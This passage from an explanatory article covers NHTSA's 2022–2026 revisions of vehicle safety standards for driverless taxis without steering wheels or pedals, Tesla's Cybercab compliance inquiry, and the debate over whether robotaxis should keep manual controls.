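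Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the Cybercab would not be subject to the limit. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, saw no reasonable way to interpret the standards so that the car would comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. NHTSA's past position supports Brooks, at least on brakes. In its 2016 letter to Google, the agency accepted software as the driver but held that the brake standard still required a foot control. Tesla may have found an argument that Google lacked, but its reasoning is not public.

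The inquiry was still open in early December. Tesla had received an extension to 30 October to answer NHTSA's questions, according to 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meanwhile, Tesla had launched the Cybercab in Dallas in November and planned to start in Miami on 10 December. Each new city makes a design change more expensive for Tesla and more awkward for NHTSA to require.

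### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA made its first major change in March 2022, with a rule on protecting occupants in a crash. The older text referred to the driver's seat and the steering wheel, which left it unclear what protection a car without them had to provide. The new rule required such a car to give people in its front seats the same protection as an ordinary car. This removed one obstacle to building cars without steering wheels, but the standards for brakes, lights and mirrors stayed the same. News reports often presented the rule as permission to build such cars.

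In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in cars that only software can drive, while keeping the requirement for automated cars that also have manual controls. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), every car would still have to stop within the same distance. Testers measure this distance from the moment a foot applies force to the pedal. In cars without a pedal, they would measure it from the moment the computer sends the electronic command to brake. A brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because no particular passenger is in charge.

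The braking command would also have to come from a system on board. A taxi could not rely solely on signals from outside to brake, so BMW's method of moving new cars around its plant would not be enough. This limit is sensible, since a taxi that did so would lose its brakes whenever it lost its connection.

The proposal tests whether the car stops when its computer gives the command, but not whether the computer gives the command at the right time. Uber's car in Tempe could have passed a stopping test. NHTSA is working on how to test the computer's decisions in a three-year, $5 million project with an arm of SAE, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Until the project finishes, the United States has no federal performance test for automated driving, while the UN rules of 2026 rely on audits of the manufacturer.

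On 9 July Morrison told the broadcaster CNBC that NHTSA would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for steering wheels in driverless cars. If a person will never drive the vehicle, he said, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) notes that he gave no timetable. As Google found in 2016, the obstacle is a set of standards that assume a driver's hands, feet or eyes, more than any rule about steering wheels. NHTSA has been working through them:

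| Subject of the standard | What it assumes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gear display | Someone selects a gear | Change proposed |
| Wipers and defrosting | Someone looks through the windscreen | Change proposed |
| Tyre information label | There is a driver's side | Change proposed |
| Brakes | Someone presses a pedal | Change proposed |
| Lights and turn signals | Someone works a switch | Change proposed |
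| Mirrors and rear display | Someone looks behind | Change planned |
| Stability control | Testers can turn a steering wheel | Change planned |

The lighting proposal came in the autumn and was open for comment until 26 November. It would also set a standard for optional cyan lamps that show when software is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The lamps would help police officers decide whether to look for a driver. One member of the public objected that other drivers might take advantage of the lamps by cutting in front of the car, expecting it to yield.

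On 31 July NHTSA also issued an interim rule that lets a company seek a commercial exemption for vehicles it has already built. 凤凰网 reported on 3 December that Morrison had said final versions of the standards would come soon. Until they take effect, the old standards apply, so a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption or an argument like Tesla's.

### Whether a taxi should keep its controls

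One reason to remove the controls is that passengers could misuse them. Someone in the front seat could kick the brake pedal by accident or press it as a joke, and an unexpected stop in fast traffic could cause a crash. A drunk passenger might grab the wheel. Taxi passengers have no training and need no licence, so letting them override a system with a good safety record would probably cause more crashes than it prevented. Google made the same argument in 2015, with much weaker evidence about its software. Removing the controls also frees space, which Zoox used for facing seats, and saves manufacturers the cost of parts that nobody should use.

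In *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, InsideEVs journalist Nico DeMattia argued instead that manufacturers should keep driver controls while the technology was still being tested on public roads. Morrison had warned developers about cars that block emergency crews and about the danger of moving those cars by remote control. DeMattia suggested that a steering wheel would be the obvious way to move them.

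His point is a good one, but it concerns a responder on the street dealing with a stationary car, not a passenger who might misuse the controls of a moving one. Manufacturers could address both concerns by locking the controls during a trip until the company or a responder released them. Factory technicians move a stalled truck at walking pace with a handset, and a taxi without a steering wheel could carry a similar device for the fire service. The device would need protection against thieves and would have to work without a mobile connection, since crews would need it most during a power cut or an earthquake.

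It is harder to provide for a passenger who sees a cyclist that the sensors have missed. Locked controls would not help, and a button that makes the car pull over would usually act too slowly. Such cases must occur occasionally, but most people in the back of a taxi are looking at their phones. To help, a passenger would have to be watching the road, understand the danger before the software did, and act correctly within a second or two.
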